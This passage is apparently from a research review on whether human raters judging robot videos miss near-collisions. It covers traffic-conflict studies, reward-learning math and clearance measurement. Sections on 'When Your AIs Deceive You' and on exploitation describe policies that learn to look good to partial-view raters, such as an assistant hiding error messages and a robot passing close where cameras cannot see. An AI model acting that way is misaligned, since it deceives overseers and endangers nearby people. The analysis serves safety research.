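| United States | 37 | 32% |
| Austria | 46 | 39% |
| Canada | 47 | 40% |
| France | 57 | 49% |
| Sweden | 60 | 51% |

The average is 35%, which only approximates a miss rate. It may be too high because the teams defined conflicts differently, so an observer may have seen an event and decided that it didn't qualify. But most conflicts reached the list only because several teams had noticed them, so the figures leave out nearly all of those that almost everybody overlooked, which biases the average downward. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

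Grayson and colleagues concluded that the teams differed mainly in which events they detected. When teams scored the same conflict, they largely agreed on its severity. The conflicts that teams left out were spread across the whole range of severity, which suggests that observers often failed to notice them, although the researchers' selection method accounts for part of this pattern.

A team's experience may also have affected which conflicts it recorded. Canada had developed its method for vehicles crossing each other's paths, and its team recorded 35% of the conflicts between cars but only 13% of those between a car and a pedestrian. However, it recorded more car-bicycle conflicts than any other team, despite having little experience of them.

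### Observers agree with each other more than with measurements

A Dutch institute measured the selected conflicts from video, by marking points on the road users four times a second and converting these into positions on the street. The researchers then compared the measurements with a severity score that combined the judgments of all eight teams. The correlation between this score and the lowest time to collision was −0.46. (It is negative because a shorter time is more dangerous.)

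The match improved to 0.60 when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship. Adding minimum distance raised it only to 0.63, while adding the type of road user raised it to 0.67. Observers rated conflicts involving pedestrians as the most severe, so they seem to have considered who could get hurt as well as how close the road users came.

Grayson and colleagues contradict themselves about the exceptions. When discussing the plotted data, they write that high-severity conflicts always had a short time to collision, but some conflicts with short times got low severity scores. They write the reverse in their summary. A correlation this weak allows both kinds of exception. A conflict with a short time and a low score is the kind that resembles a false approval.

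In 14 of the 117 selected cases, observers recorded a conflict even though measurements showed that the road users were not on a collision course, which the strict definition requires. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that more recent checks with accurate video software also found many serious conflicts in which the road users would have missed each other by a tiny margin. People looking for danger apparently count very narrow misses as conflicts too. In the example pass, the base would miss a standing person by 0.10 m, so it is not on a collision course, but an observer might still record a conflict.

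*The traffic conflict technique* (1984) has the clearest figures for judgments made from film. Two groups of people rated the severity of filmed conflicts, and each person rated every conflict three times. Correlations between different people's ratings, and between the same person's repeated ratings, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, but correlations with an objective measure of severity were only 0.43 to 0.66.

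Inconsistent rating can't explain that gap. If the observers had judged exactly what the objective measure captured, a reliability of 0.82 would have allowed a correlation of up to √0.82, or about 0.91. Either the observers shared the same errors, or they also judged something the objective measure didn't cover.

A correlation is not a false-approval rate, since it would stay the same if everybody rated every conflict as half as dangerous. But it does imply a rate if one assumes that raters reject the right number of clips. Suppose that ratings and measurements together follow the standard two-variable bell curve, and that raters reject the half of the clips that look more dangerous to them. The share of the truly more dangerous half that they approve is then

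1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. This gives 36% for a correlation of 0.43 and 27% for 0.66, compared with 50% for guessing. If raters instead reject only the tenth that looks most dangerous, they approve about 72% or 57% of the truly most dangerous tenth, compared with 90% for guessing. Many of these would be borderline cases, and the calculation treats the objective measure as the whole truth about danger, so the percentages are only illustrative. They do show that raters who agree with each other almost perfectly could still approve a large share of near-collisions.

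Selecting observers and giving them clearer instructions improves their scoring. *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, a thesis from the University of Nottingham, reports that the best observers' scores correlated at up to 0.83 with those of experts who had watched the film many times. A new recording method, based on what experienced observers looked for, raised observers' agreement with the reference scores from 0.66 to 0.76. However, agreement with experts who watched the same film is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a measurement.

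People who rate robot videos have usually had no such training, so *Untrained human observers are reliable judges of traffic conflict dangerousness* is more relevant to them. In that study, untrained people rated how dangerous filmed conflicts were, and their ratings were a reliable and valid estimate of the measure used in DOCTOR, a Dutch observation technique. This is encouraging, but the participants knew they were judging danger and saw only films of conflicts.

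### How far the traffic results apply to robot raters

The most important difference is probably the task. Traffic observers are there to find conflicts, while a rater judges everything the robot does and may be watching whether the cup reaches the table. Even trained observers looking for conflicts left out a third of the selected ones, so raters who are also attending to other things are likely to overlook more, which would raise the false-approval rate. Lack of training probably raises it too, though the DOCTOR result suggests that training matters less than telling people what to judge.

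Raters also lose a useful cue when nobody takes evasive action. *What constitutes traffic event severity in terms of human danger perception?* (Yastremska-Kravchenko, Laureshyn and colleagues, 2022) studied video of cyclists riding straight through a junction while a motor vehicle turned across their path. The conditions at the start of the evasive action best explained which situations people judged dangerous. When a robot drives past someone who hasn't noticed it, nobody brakes or jumps aside, so there may be no such moment to catch the rater's attention. This again raises the false-approval rate, particularly for people facing away from the robot.

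Distances are also harder for robot raters to judge. A traffic observer who overestimates a 10 m distance by 10% gets a time to accident of 1.3 s instead of 1.2 s, which hardly matters. For a robot rater, a 10% error in placing the person can be several times the clearance. Traffic observers have also stood at the junction and measured parts of it. Laureshyn and Várhelyi advise even observers who work from video to visit the site, because film shows a limited area from an unfamiliar angle. Robot raters rarely see the room where the robot was working, which is another reason to expect more false approvals from them.

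Raters have one advantage over the Malmö teams, who had to watch a busy junction for hours and saw each event once. A rater usually sees one robot in a short clip and may be able to replay it. If observers' main difficulty is noticing conflicts, this could reduce false approvals considerably, but it would not help a rater who looks straight at the gap and overestimates its width.

The traffic figures probably overstate how well raters do when they judge the whole task from a single camera. They may be more accurate for raters whom the developer has asked to look for close passes, at least when the camera shows the gap between robot and person from the side.

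The severity thresholds don't carry over to robots. In Laureshyn and Várhelyi's example data, a conflict between a cyclist and a car with a time to accident of 0.8 s counts as non-serious because the speed was only 11 km/h. The example base travels at 5.4 km/h, so most of its near-collisions would probably count as non-serious on the Swedish diagram.

### The same robot approach, live and on video

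*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, a pilot study by Woods, Walters and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire, tested whether video trials can substitute for live ones. In the live trial, a robot fetched an object and approached participants from different directions. The same people also judged videos of an identical scenario. Their preferences and opinions showed moderate to high agreement between the live and video trials, but Woods and colleagues warned that video trials were at an early stage and should not replace live ones.

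*Methodological Issues in HRI*, a later paper by Woods, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reports a high degree of agreement between live and video trials. In both, people who were sitting down or standing with their back to a wall strongly disliked a robot coming straight at them and preferred it to come from the front left or front right. A frontal approach was more acceptable to people standing in an open space. People seldom chose an approach from behind as their favourite, but they generally accepted it if it was more convenient.

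These results support using video to learn which approach directions people prefer. They give much less support for using it to judge near-collisions, because a viewer can see that a robot is coming from the front without knowing how far away it is. Someone could even predict from a written description that people dislike a frontal approach.

People can also rank approaches the same way live and on video even if they misjudge every distance on video. Suppose three approaches leave gaps of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 m, and the video makes them look 50% wider, at 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20 m. Viewers who prefer more room will rank the three in the same order both times. But if they reject any approach closer than 0.25 m, they will reject the first one live and approve it on video. High agreement about preferences can therefore occur with a high false-approval rate.

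The example also suggests that comparing two clips is safer than approving one on its own, provided both were filmed from the same position with the same lens and are equally distorted. If the clips come from different cameras, the ranking can be wrong too.

Jafari and colleagues' volunteers were often comfortable with passes within 1 m, so raters who go by comfort will approve many near-collisions even if better video lets them judge the distance correctly.

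Taking part in both trials may have made people's answers more alike. Anyone who met the robot first knew its size and how it moved when they watched the video, and may have remembered how they had felt. Raters usually have no such experience, so they will probably make more mistakes about distance and approve more near-collisions than these participants would have. A robot that brings someone an object also has to stop beside them, which keeps its closest position in view. The example base passes the person in a fraction of a second, so a rater has far less time to notice how close it came.

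When a robot approaches from behind, the person can't see it and may accept the approach without knowing how close it came. A well-placed camera shows both of them, so a rater watching the video could catch a near-collision that the person missed.

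## What false approvals teach a robot

A false approval lets one bad clip through if a developer uses ratings only to check a robot, but it can make the robot pass close to people more often if the developer uses the ratings for training.

The argument for this has four premises: some close passes look wide on video; raters reward something that close passes provide, such as speed; the reward model learns this preference from their choices; and training then makes close passes more frequent. The first premise is fairly certain from geometry, at least when the gap lies along the camera's line of sight, but the other three need more support.

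### A worked example

Suppose the example base can take two routes past a standing person. One goes round a table, stays well clear of the person and takes 8 s. The other passes 0.10 m from the person and takes 7 s. Raters compare full recordings of the two routes, and when they see no danger in either, they prefer the faster one 70% of the time. These figures are hypothetical.

Statisticians call the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to predict raters' choices the Bradley-Terry model. Solving it for the difference in reward gives

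reward gap = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

in favour of the close route.

If raters notice a share q of the close passes and reject them by choosing the wide route, they choose the close route in 0.7(1 − q) of comparisons. They choose the wide route more often only when q exceeds about 29%, because 0.7(1 − q) is then below 0.5.

| Close passes that raters notice (q) | Comparisons in which they choose the close route | Reward gap in favour of the close route |
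|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 70% | 21% | −1.32 |

Raters could miss 70% of the close passes and still teach the robot to prefer the wide route, which is partly reassuring. The share they must notice depends on how often they choose the faster route when they miss a close pass. It is 9% if they choose the faster route 55% of the time, and it approaches 50% as that rate nears 100%.

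The calculation assumes that raters never mistake the wide route for a dangerous one, but in Wang and colleagues' test on real recordings, GPT-5.5 flagged 64% of the safe clips and 68% of the near-collisions. Suppose it flagged the two routes independently at those rates, chose the unflagged route when it flagged only one, and otherwise chose the faster route 70% of the time. It would still choose the close route in 59% of comparisons.

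### Do raters prefer what close passes offer?

A literature search found no measurement of how often raters prefer a faster pass that came close to someone. Researchers have made assumptions instead. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates a teacher who gives a weight of 0.30 to the robot's progress and 0.10 to its minimum clearance from pedestrians. *SPLC* (2026) assigns preference labels using a fixed order of criteria, with collisions first and progress towards the goal lower down. If neither of two clips contained a collision, the one with more progress would win, even if it showed a near-collision, unless another criterion separated them.

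Other researchers assume that people care about distance. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) states that users typically want a robot arm to keep some clearance from obstacles, even if this takes longer. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) hypothesizes that people put safety before the task as a robot nears the limit of what they consider safe. Both ideas are plausible, but they apply to people who can judge the distance, and a rater who thinks the gap is a metre wide has no reason to give up the faster route.

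People may also approve a robot's distance because they like what it has just done. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop, where they sorted crates that a humanoid robot fetched and carried away. Participants judged whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance" from the others in the room. The system prompted one group to answer after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt, and on average 93% of their answers were positive. The other group chose when to answer, and on average 78% of their answers were positive.

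The self-timed answers agreed much better than the prompted ones with participants' later ratings of how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues also compared the answers with the inverse of time to collision and found weak evidence that the self-timed ones better reflected danger to the participant. They suggest that prompts at the end of a delivery may have encouraged positive answers. However, the robot stopped automatically within 1 m of anyone, so many of those positive answers may have been correct.

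### From choices to a reward

If raters consistently choose the close route 70% of the time, a reward model with enough data will learn to predict that. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that 10% of answers are random, which makes this slightly worse, because the observed 70% then implies a true preference of 72% and the reward gap rises to 0.96.

It is harder to predict which feature of the close route the model will reward. The two recordings differ in duration and in the position and straightness of the robot's path. If the model rewards finishing sooner, the robot will pass close to people only where this saves time. If it rewards the path beside the person, the robot may pass close to people even where there is plenty of room. Raters watching clips of one or two seconds couldn't tell that one route took 7 s and the other 8 s, but they might still prefer a robot heading straight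 for its goal to one making a detour.

Developers can deliberately add examples of danger to the training data. *HALO* (2025) learns a navigation reward from human preference scores on recordings of real robots, and it adds about 100 short recordings that end before the robot would have collided or done something else unsafe. These should help the reward model recognise a robot heading for a person. They may not help with a close pass that looks wide on video, because nothing in the picture resembles those examples.

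### From a reward to a habit

Training can turn a moderate preference into nearly uniform behaviour. Developers often penalise the new policy for departing from the old one, and call the strength of this penalty β. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of one behaviour against another according to

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If the base initially takes each route half the time and the gap is 0.85, it will take the close route 70% of the time with β = 1, 84% with β = 0.5 and 99% with β = 0.2. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes this reward always takes the close route.

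In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed a similar effect with a robot arm told to open the middle one of several drawers. They trained it in simulation using scores from the rating model Robometer. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which it opened another drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they instead trained it on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not change significantly.

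They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each type of training:

| Training | Opened the correct drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None of these rewards | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer's scores had worked. The model's overall accuracy was also misleading. It was good because the robot achieved little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise, but the model could barely tell the correct drawer from the wrong one.

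Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but well above the 0.32 average for all attempts. Luo and colleagues explain the result with the rule that gentle training makes a behaviour more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviours it competes with, even if the correct behaviour scores higher.

Training can make close passes more common even when raters prefer wide ones. Suppose that before training, the robot fails to arrive in 60% of runs, for a reward of 0. It takes the wide route in 20%, for a reward of 2.0, and the close one in 20%, for 1.5. Training with β = 1 raises the share of close passes to 30%, mostly by replacing runs that used to fail. Stronger training, with β = 0.2, reduces it to 8%. A developer who stopped early would have a more useful robot that also passed close to people more often.

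Developers can also use the rule as a check before training. They record the existing policy, label each run, score the runs with the reward model and check whether the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the competing behaviours. The rule's prediction was right in all nine studies, though Luo and colleagues made two of the predictions after training. The check needed 120 to 512 recordings, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues suggest that people could label real-robot recordings by watching them. That works for a drawer, but for near-collisions it would bring back the raters' mistakes, so the labels should come from measured clearances.

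### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of training on ratings from people who see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and judges the clip by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary training treats this as a judgment of what actually happened, so even with unlimited comparisons it favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

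One example is a software assistant that can hide error messages while installing a program. A rater who sees no message has to guess whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. If the rater considers a hidden failure unlikely enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant switched to hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

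The same reasoning applies to two robot passes that produce the same image, one with a clearance of 0.10 m and the other with 1 m. Suppose both take 7 s, and the rater values the faster trip at 0.85 and a visibly wide 8 s route at 0. A near-collision costs 5, so the true value of the close pass is −4.15. If the rater believes there is a probability b that the pass was close, either clip is worth

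0.85 − 5b

to that rater. This is more than the slow route's value of 0 as long as b is below 17%.

Suppose b is 2% and the only fast route leaves 0.10 m. The clip then looks worth 0.75 although its true value is −4.15, so training favours the fast route over the safe one. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better than the best policy and leads the rater to overestimate its behaviour more. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

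A suspicious rater causes a different problem. If b is 30% and the fast route keeps the robot a metre from the person, the rater values the clip at −0.65, although its true value is 0.85. The robot learns to take the visibly safe 8 s route and wastes a second on every trip. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that a policy that looks best to the rater but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the rater. The proof assumes that the same event always produces the same observation.

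The theory also covers an unrealistic case in which raters make no error on average because they know the robot's policy exactly and reason perfectly about it. In the example, raters might be right before training to believe there is a 2% chance that the image shows a close pass. If training then leads the robot to produce that image only by passing close, the correct belief becomes 100%. Raters who never learn the true clearances have no reason to change their belief, so they make mistakes more often.

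### When the true reward cannot be recovered

A developer might try to correct for the rater's belief. Suppose the developer knows that b is 2%. The ratings then reveal only a weighted average of the two values:

0.98 × value of the 1 m pass + 0.02 × value of the 0.10 m pass = 0.75

The true values, 0.85 for the wide pass and −4.15 for the close one, satisfy this equation. So do 0.75 for both passes, or 0.56 for the wide one and +10 for the close one. A reward that strongly favours near-collisions therefore fits the ratings perfectly, and more ratings of the same image won't rule it out. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. They prove that the true reward can be recovered, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, only if there is no ambiguity.

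A second camera could remove this error. If a view from behind shows the 0.10 m gap clearly, the rater's judgment gives the close pass a value of −4.15, and the equation then gives the wide pass a value of 0.85.

Lang and colleagues tested this type of correction in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training did not produce the best behaviour in any of them, while training that used the rater's beliefs produced it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings left the correct reward uncertain.

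It is hard to specify what a rater believes about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, which for a robot could include how close it came and how long it took. In one example, a reviewer fails to notice a security flaw in a piece of code, so the ratings are consistent with a reward that favours such flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewer does notice a flaw removes this ambiguity, even if the reviewer still misses the first.

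By the same reasoning, one near-collision that a rater recognised could be enough to determine how much the rater dislikes closeness, but the developer would have to know what the rater believed about each of the other clips. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to know people's beliefs exactly and propose approximating them with large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they don't test this.

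In the case of the false grasp, the developer would credit the raters' approval to the grasp the raters thought they saw. Similarly, if a close pass looked wide on video, the developer would credit the approval to a wide pass. This requires knowing the true clearance, and a developer who knows it could include it in the reward directly.

### Drift and exploitation

A robot can learn to pass close to people through drift or exploitation. In drift, nobody penalises closeness, so the robot comes close whenever this helps it do something else. In exploitation, the robot earns more reward in positions where the camera can't show how far it is from a person, so it learns to favour those positions.

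A robot can drift toward passing closer to people even when no camera or rater is involved. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) uses a hand-written reward that gives +5 for reaching the goal and −5 for a collision with a pedestrian. It also rewards progress and deducts 0.01 at every step, but has no term for clearance. If there are ten steps a second, a route that is one second faster loses 0.1 less. A collision lowers the total by about 10, counting the lost reward for arriving. The faster route therefore scores higher on average if it adds less than about one percentage point to the risk of a collision, however close it comes to people. Ratings have the same effect if raters notice contact but not closeness.

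Exploitation can occur even if raters notice enough close passes on average. Suppose they notice 60% of close passes in which the gap between robot and person lies across the view, and 5% of those in which it lies along the line of sight. If the two kinds are equally common, raters notice 32.5% overall, which is above the 29% threshold. But the reward gap is −0.94 for close passes across the view and +0.69 for those along the line of sight. If the reward model can distinguish them, training will remove close passes across the view and increase those along the line of sight. The false-approval rate would then rise from 67.5% to 95%, so a rate measured before training can be far too low for the trained robot.

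To learn to come close to people where the camera can't see, the robot must be able to sense something related to the camera's position. If the camera is fixed, the robot only needs to sense its own location in the room. A camera mounted on the robot is more worrying, because its blind areas move with the robot. If that camera faces forward, the robot could learn to swing its rear corners close to people in any room.

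A developer who has recorded the clearances can check where the close passes occur. Exploitation is likely if they cluster along the camera's line of sight, while drift is the better explanation if they occur wherever a shortcut exists. Moving the camera could stop exploitation, but it would do little about drift if raters don't object to close passes they can see.

### Three objections

Passing close to someone may save too little time for training to favour it. At 1.5 m/s, the 7 s route is 10.5 m long. In open space, moving its midpoint a metre further from the person adds only 0.13 s, which raters would hardly notice. The midpoint would have to move 2.9 m to the side to add a full second. This objection is strong for large rooms but weaker for a narrow corridor or a kitchen, where a robot that doesn't pass close may have to wait until the person moves.

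Separate safety limits may also prevent close passes. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) describes rewards that penalize a robot for coming closer to a person than a set distance. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a cost that varies continuously across zones around each person, but leaves a human preference study and real-robot tests for future work.

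In the worked example, a penalty of less than 0.85 would be too small, because the close route would still earn the higher reward. A rule that stops the robot whenever it comes within a set distance of a person can't be outweighed by reward, but it depends on sensors detecting the person. Even where the rule works, false approvals can affect how the robot behaves beyond that distance.

The third objection is that using varied cameras may average out the errors. If raters reject every close pass they can see, the gap needs to be visible in only a little over 29% of comparisons to turn the preference against the close route. Choosing the camera at random for each run would also make the errors hard to exploit, because the robot would have no information about which positions were hidden.

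This works well for errors that depend on the viewing angle, but not for errors common to all the cameras, such as a low frame rate. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model trained on varied camera views. Its developers still expect predictions to get worse when something blocks the view, and they provide a way to measure the model's confidence. Robot developers could use this measure to discard doubtful scores, but it would miss cases where the model is confident that a gap is wider than it is.

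### Evidence from real robots

A limited search found no real robot that had learned near-collisions from mistaken approvals. In the false-grasp case, human raters judged the robot, but it was simulated and no person was near it. Luo and colleagues used a real arm, but a model supplied the reward, and the arm learned to open the wrong drawer.

Few studies would have detected false approvals teaching a robot to come closer to people. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, published from 2020 to 2025, in which people's feedback helped train a robot. Only four focused on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and only one measured how safe people felt. Most evaluated how well the robot did its task, which could improve even as the robot came closer to people.

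Feedback can make a robot safer when people can feel what it does. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016), people took objects from a robot and rated the handovers. The policy the robot learned significantly reduced the forces on the person during fast handovers. The raters could feel how hard the robot pulled, which someone watching a video could not.

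## Showing raters measured distance and speed

Robots usually record joint angles and wheel movement as well as video, and many carry sensors that measure distance. A developer who keeps these records can calculate the distance between the robot and the person, so raters don't have to guess it from the video.

### Calculating clearance for a recorded clip

All the recordings need the same clock and the same coordinates. If the log of the person's position runs 0.1 s behind the robot's log, the example base will be 0.15 m out of place relative to the person.

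The robot is easier to locate than the person. Software starts at the base and uses the length of each part and the angle of each joint to calculate where every part is, a method called forward kinematics. An error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder moves a gripper 0.8 m away by only 1.4 mm. For a mobile robot, the software also needs the base's position and heading in the room, and a heading error of 1 degree moves the same gripper by 1.4 cm. What the robot is carrying can't be calculated from joint angles, so somebody has to add the tool and the load to the model. If the model leaves out a tray that overhangs the side of the base by 0.10 m, the software will report a clearance of 0.10 m when the tray is touching the person.

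The person has no joint sensors, so their position must come from outside:

- A depth camera measures the distance Z to whatever appears at each pixel. The sideways position then follows from the camera formula, X = x · Z / f. Software finds the shoulders, elbows and other joints in the colour picture and looks up their distances.
- Motion capture uses several cameras around the room, often with markers on the person's body. It is accurate, but few homes have it.
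- A calibrated floor plane needs only one ordinary camera. Somebody measures how the camera sits relative to the floor, and software converts the pixel where a foot touches the floor into a position in metres. This method doesn't locate a raised arm.
- A laser scanner near the floor measures distances to the legs. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), software drew a box around the laser points from the person and used its centre as their position. If one leg hid the other, the centre was that of a single leg. With feet 0.3 m apart, the person would seem to jump 0.15 m sideways.

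The next step gives both bodies a volume. A common choice is the capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, which needs only two end points and a radius. *Safe Human-to-Humanoid Motion Imitation Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses seven capsules for the robot and seven for the person: the torso, upper arms, forearms and thighs. The clearance between two capsules is

distance between their centre lines − radius of one − radius of the other

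and the clearance between the bodies is the smallest result over all 49 pairs. If the centre line of the robot's forearm is 0.21 m from that of the person's upper arm, and the radii are 0.05 m and 0.06 m, the clearance is 0.10 m. A thick coat could easily use up 2 cm of that. The seven capsules also include no separate head or hands, which a developer checking for near-collisions would want to add.

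The software can then calculate approach speed from successive clearances, but subtracting one frame's clearance from the next gives a poor estimate. If each clearance has an independent error of 0.03 m and the frames are 1/30 s apart, the error in the speed is

√2 × 0.03 × 30 ≈ 1.3 m/s

which is almost as large as the example base's speed. Comparing clearances 0.2 s apart reduces the error to 0.21 m/s, at the cost of averaging over 0.30 m of travel.

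Noise also biases the minimum distance downward. The side of the example base stays 0.10 m from the person for about ten frames. If the ten readings have independent errors of 0.03 m, the lowest will on average be about 0.05 m too low, and the clip would show a clearance of 0.05 m. Smoothing the readings before taking the minimum removes most of this bias. Missing frames bias the minimum upward.

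### What the sensors get wrong

In *FRESHR-GSI*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) describe a system that measures distance and speed with a depth camera, either on the robot or on a second robot that watches from outside. They tested its accuracy in a simulator, with one person walking along three paths.

| Position of the camera | Average error in distance | Average error in speed |
|---|---|---|
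| On the robot near the person | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| On an observing robot | 5.1% | 9.6% |

At a distance of 2 m, these errors are 0.23 m when measured from the robot and 0.10 m when measured from the observer. At a relative speed of 1.5 m/s, they are 0.25 m/s and 0.14 m/s. Pandey and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to noise in the depth readings. They expect an observer to do better because it usually keeps both the robot and the person in view, whereas a person can easily walk out of the robot's own camera view. The percentages come from a simulation with one person, so they are at best a rough guide to the errors in a crowded kitchen.

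The system also reports an average distance rather than clearance as defined here. It averages the distances from the robot's position to each visible point on the person's skeleton, giving more weight to points located with higher confidence. If one hand is 0.3 m from the robot and nine other points average 0.9 m, the system would report 0.84 m with equal weights. A developer could use the same data to find the nearest point, although a single point is noisier than an average.

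Depth cameras have particular trouble when the robot is closest to the person. *Visual feedback for humans about robots’ perception in collaborative environments* (Gassó Loncan, Olivares-Alarcos and Alenyà, 2020) used one that works from 0.8 m to 3.5 m. If the example base had such a camera at its front, the measurements would stop about 0.8 m before the base drew level with the person.

A developer could estimate the rest by assuming the person stayed where the camera last measured them and using the wheel records to track the base. This works well if the person stood still. But the base takes about 0.5 s to cover the last 0.8 m, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s could move 0.85 m in that time. A camera elsewhere in the room would make this assumption unnecessary.

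### Measuring with one ordinary camera

Many existing clips have no depth data. Taiwo and Ekechi tested what software can recover from such video, and judged the results by the decisions a robot would make from them. In their earlier one-participant study, a robot that considered only sideways distance had missed no dangerous moments but had stopped unnecessarily in 65% of frames, and they wanted to know why.

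Part of the reason is that a person's sideways distance from the robot never exceeds their distance along the floor. A robot that stops based on sideways distance therefore stops for everyone who is close, but also for many people who are farther away.

To study how much of the error came from the camera, the researchers used video of pedestrians in which people had marked everyone's floor position by hand, 2.5 times per second of footage. They added simulated stationary robots, which were discs of radius 0.30 m at points 1 m apart. Each combination of a pedestrian, a robot and a frame counted as one decision to stop or proceed. They used the first half of each video for calibration and tested on different pedestrians in the second half.

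In the two test scenes, Zara01 and Hotel, depth errors were 0.44 to 1.71 m, while sideways errors were 0.20 to 0.26 m. Depth Anything V2, a program that estimates depth from the picture's general appearance, had depth errors between those of the floor-plane and body-size methods. They were 0.78 m and 0.64 m after the researchers calibrated the program for each scene.

The larger problem was that the software detected only 43% of the pedestrians in Zara01 and 26% in Hotel. The table shows the results with the floor-plane method when a clearance below 0.5 m counts as dangerous. "Missed" is the share of dangerous moments in which the robot would have proceeded, and "false stops" is the share of safe moments in which it would have stopped. The last two rows subtract a margin of one or two times the estimated error from the measured clearance.

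| Rule | Zara01: missed | Zara01: false stops | Hotel: missed | Hotel: false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance only | 38.8% | 5.75% | 70.6% | 3.45% |
| Floor distance | 56.7% | 0.47% | 77.5% | 0.30% |
| Floor distance, margin of one error | 43.3% | 1.57% | 67.4% | 1.45% |
| Floor distance, margin of two errors | 37.9% | 3.27% | 65.2% | 3.37% |

The floor-distance rule missed 56.7% of dangerous moments in Zara01, 33.0% because the software had no position for the person and 23.7% because the position was wrong. In Hotel, these two causes accounted for 64.2% and 13.3% of dangerous moments. Adding a margin doesn't help when the software hasn't found the person.

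The margin worked well for people who had been detected, provided their estimated position was fairly accurate. Taiwo and Ekechi tried four danger thresholds in each of the two scenes, giving eight cases. With the floor-plane method, a margin of two errors missed no more danger than the sideways rule in any case, and it caused fewer false stops in seven. With the body-size method, whose errors were about a metre or more, the same margin caused 2.4 to 3.3 times as many false stops as the sideways rule.

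Detection rates would probably be higher for robot clips than in this study. The study's cameras looked down on outdoor areas, and the researchers hadn't trained the detector for such views. A person 4 m from a camera in a living room is much easier to find. Even there, the robot may hide most of the person at the closest moment, when the measurement matters most. Software that reviews a recording should therefore report "unknown" when it can't find the person, rather than assume the way is clear, as the robots in this study would have.

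Depth software may give unreliable distances when applied to clips without calibration. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, used the program Depth Pro to estimate the distance between a robot's gripper and a visible danger from single frames. They kept only scenes in which they could see the gripper and reproduce the estimated geometry without adjusting it. This left 815 of 2,157 scenes from one collection and 166 of 399 from another, and removed most of the first collection's frames showing danger to a person's body. The videos were computer-generated, so there were no true distances to compare with, and Vo and Phung warn that by "measured" they don't mean the geometry is known to be correct.

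Estimated depth didn't help a vision-language model either. When Wang and colleagues added it to the colour pictures in TouchSafeBench, GPT-5.5's score for recognising contact with the person fell from 61.5 to 54.7.

### What an error of 0.5 m means for a gap of 0.10 m

The floor-plane method's total error along the floor was 0.59 m in one scene and 0.51 m in the other, so an error of about 0.5 m is realistic for a calibrated single camera. If the true clearance is 0.10 m, an error of that size could give a reading of 0.60 m, which looks like a comfortable pass, or −0.40 m, which would mean the robot was inside the person.

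Suppose software rejects any clip in which the measured clearance, minus a margin, is below 0.30 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Typical error | Margin | 0.10 m pass accepted | 1 m pass rejected | 2 m pass rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | None | 34% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 m | 1 m | 0.8% | 73% | 8% |
| 0.03 m | 0.06 m | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

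If the measured distance has an error of 0.5 m, the developer has to either accept a third of the near-collisions or throw away most of the passes at 1 m. With an error of 0.03 m, close to the 25 mm that Sampieri and colleagues' three-camera system achieved for people's joints, the developer can easily tell the two apart. A measurement is therefore not necessarily better than a rater's guess, and anyone who shows raters a measurement should also show its error.

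### Ways to show the result

The simplest display is a number beside the clip, such as "minimum clearance 0.10 m, error 0.03 m". A graph of clearance over time, with a marker that moves as the clip plays, also shows when the closest moment occurred. The rater can then pause the clip at that moment and check the measurement against the picture.

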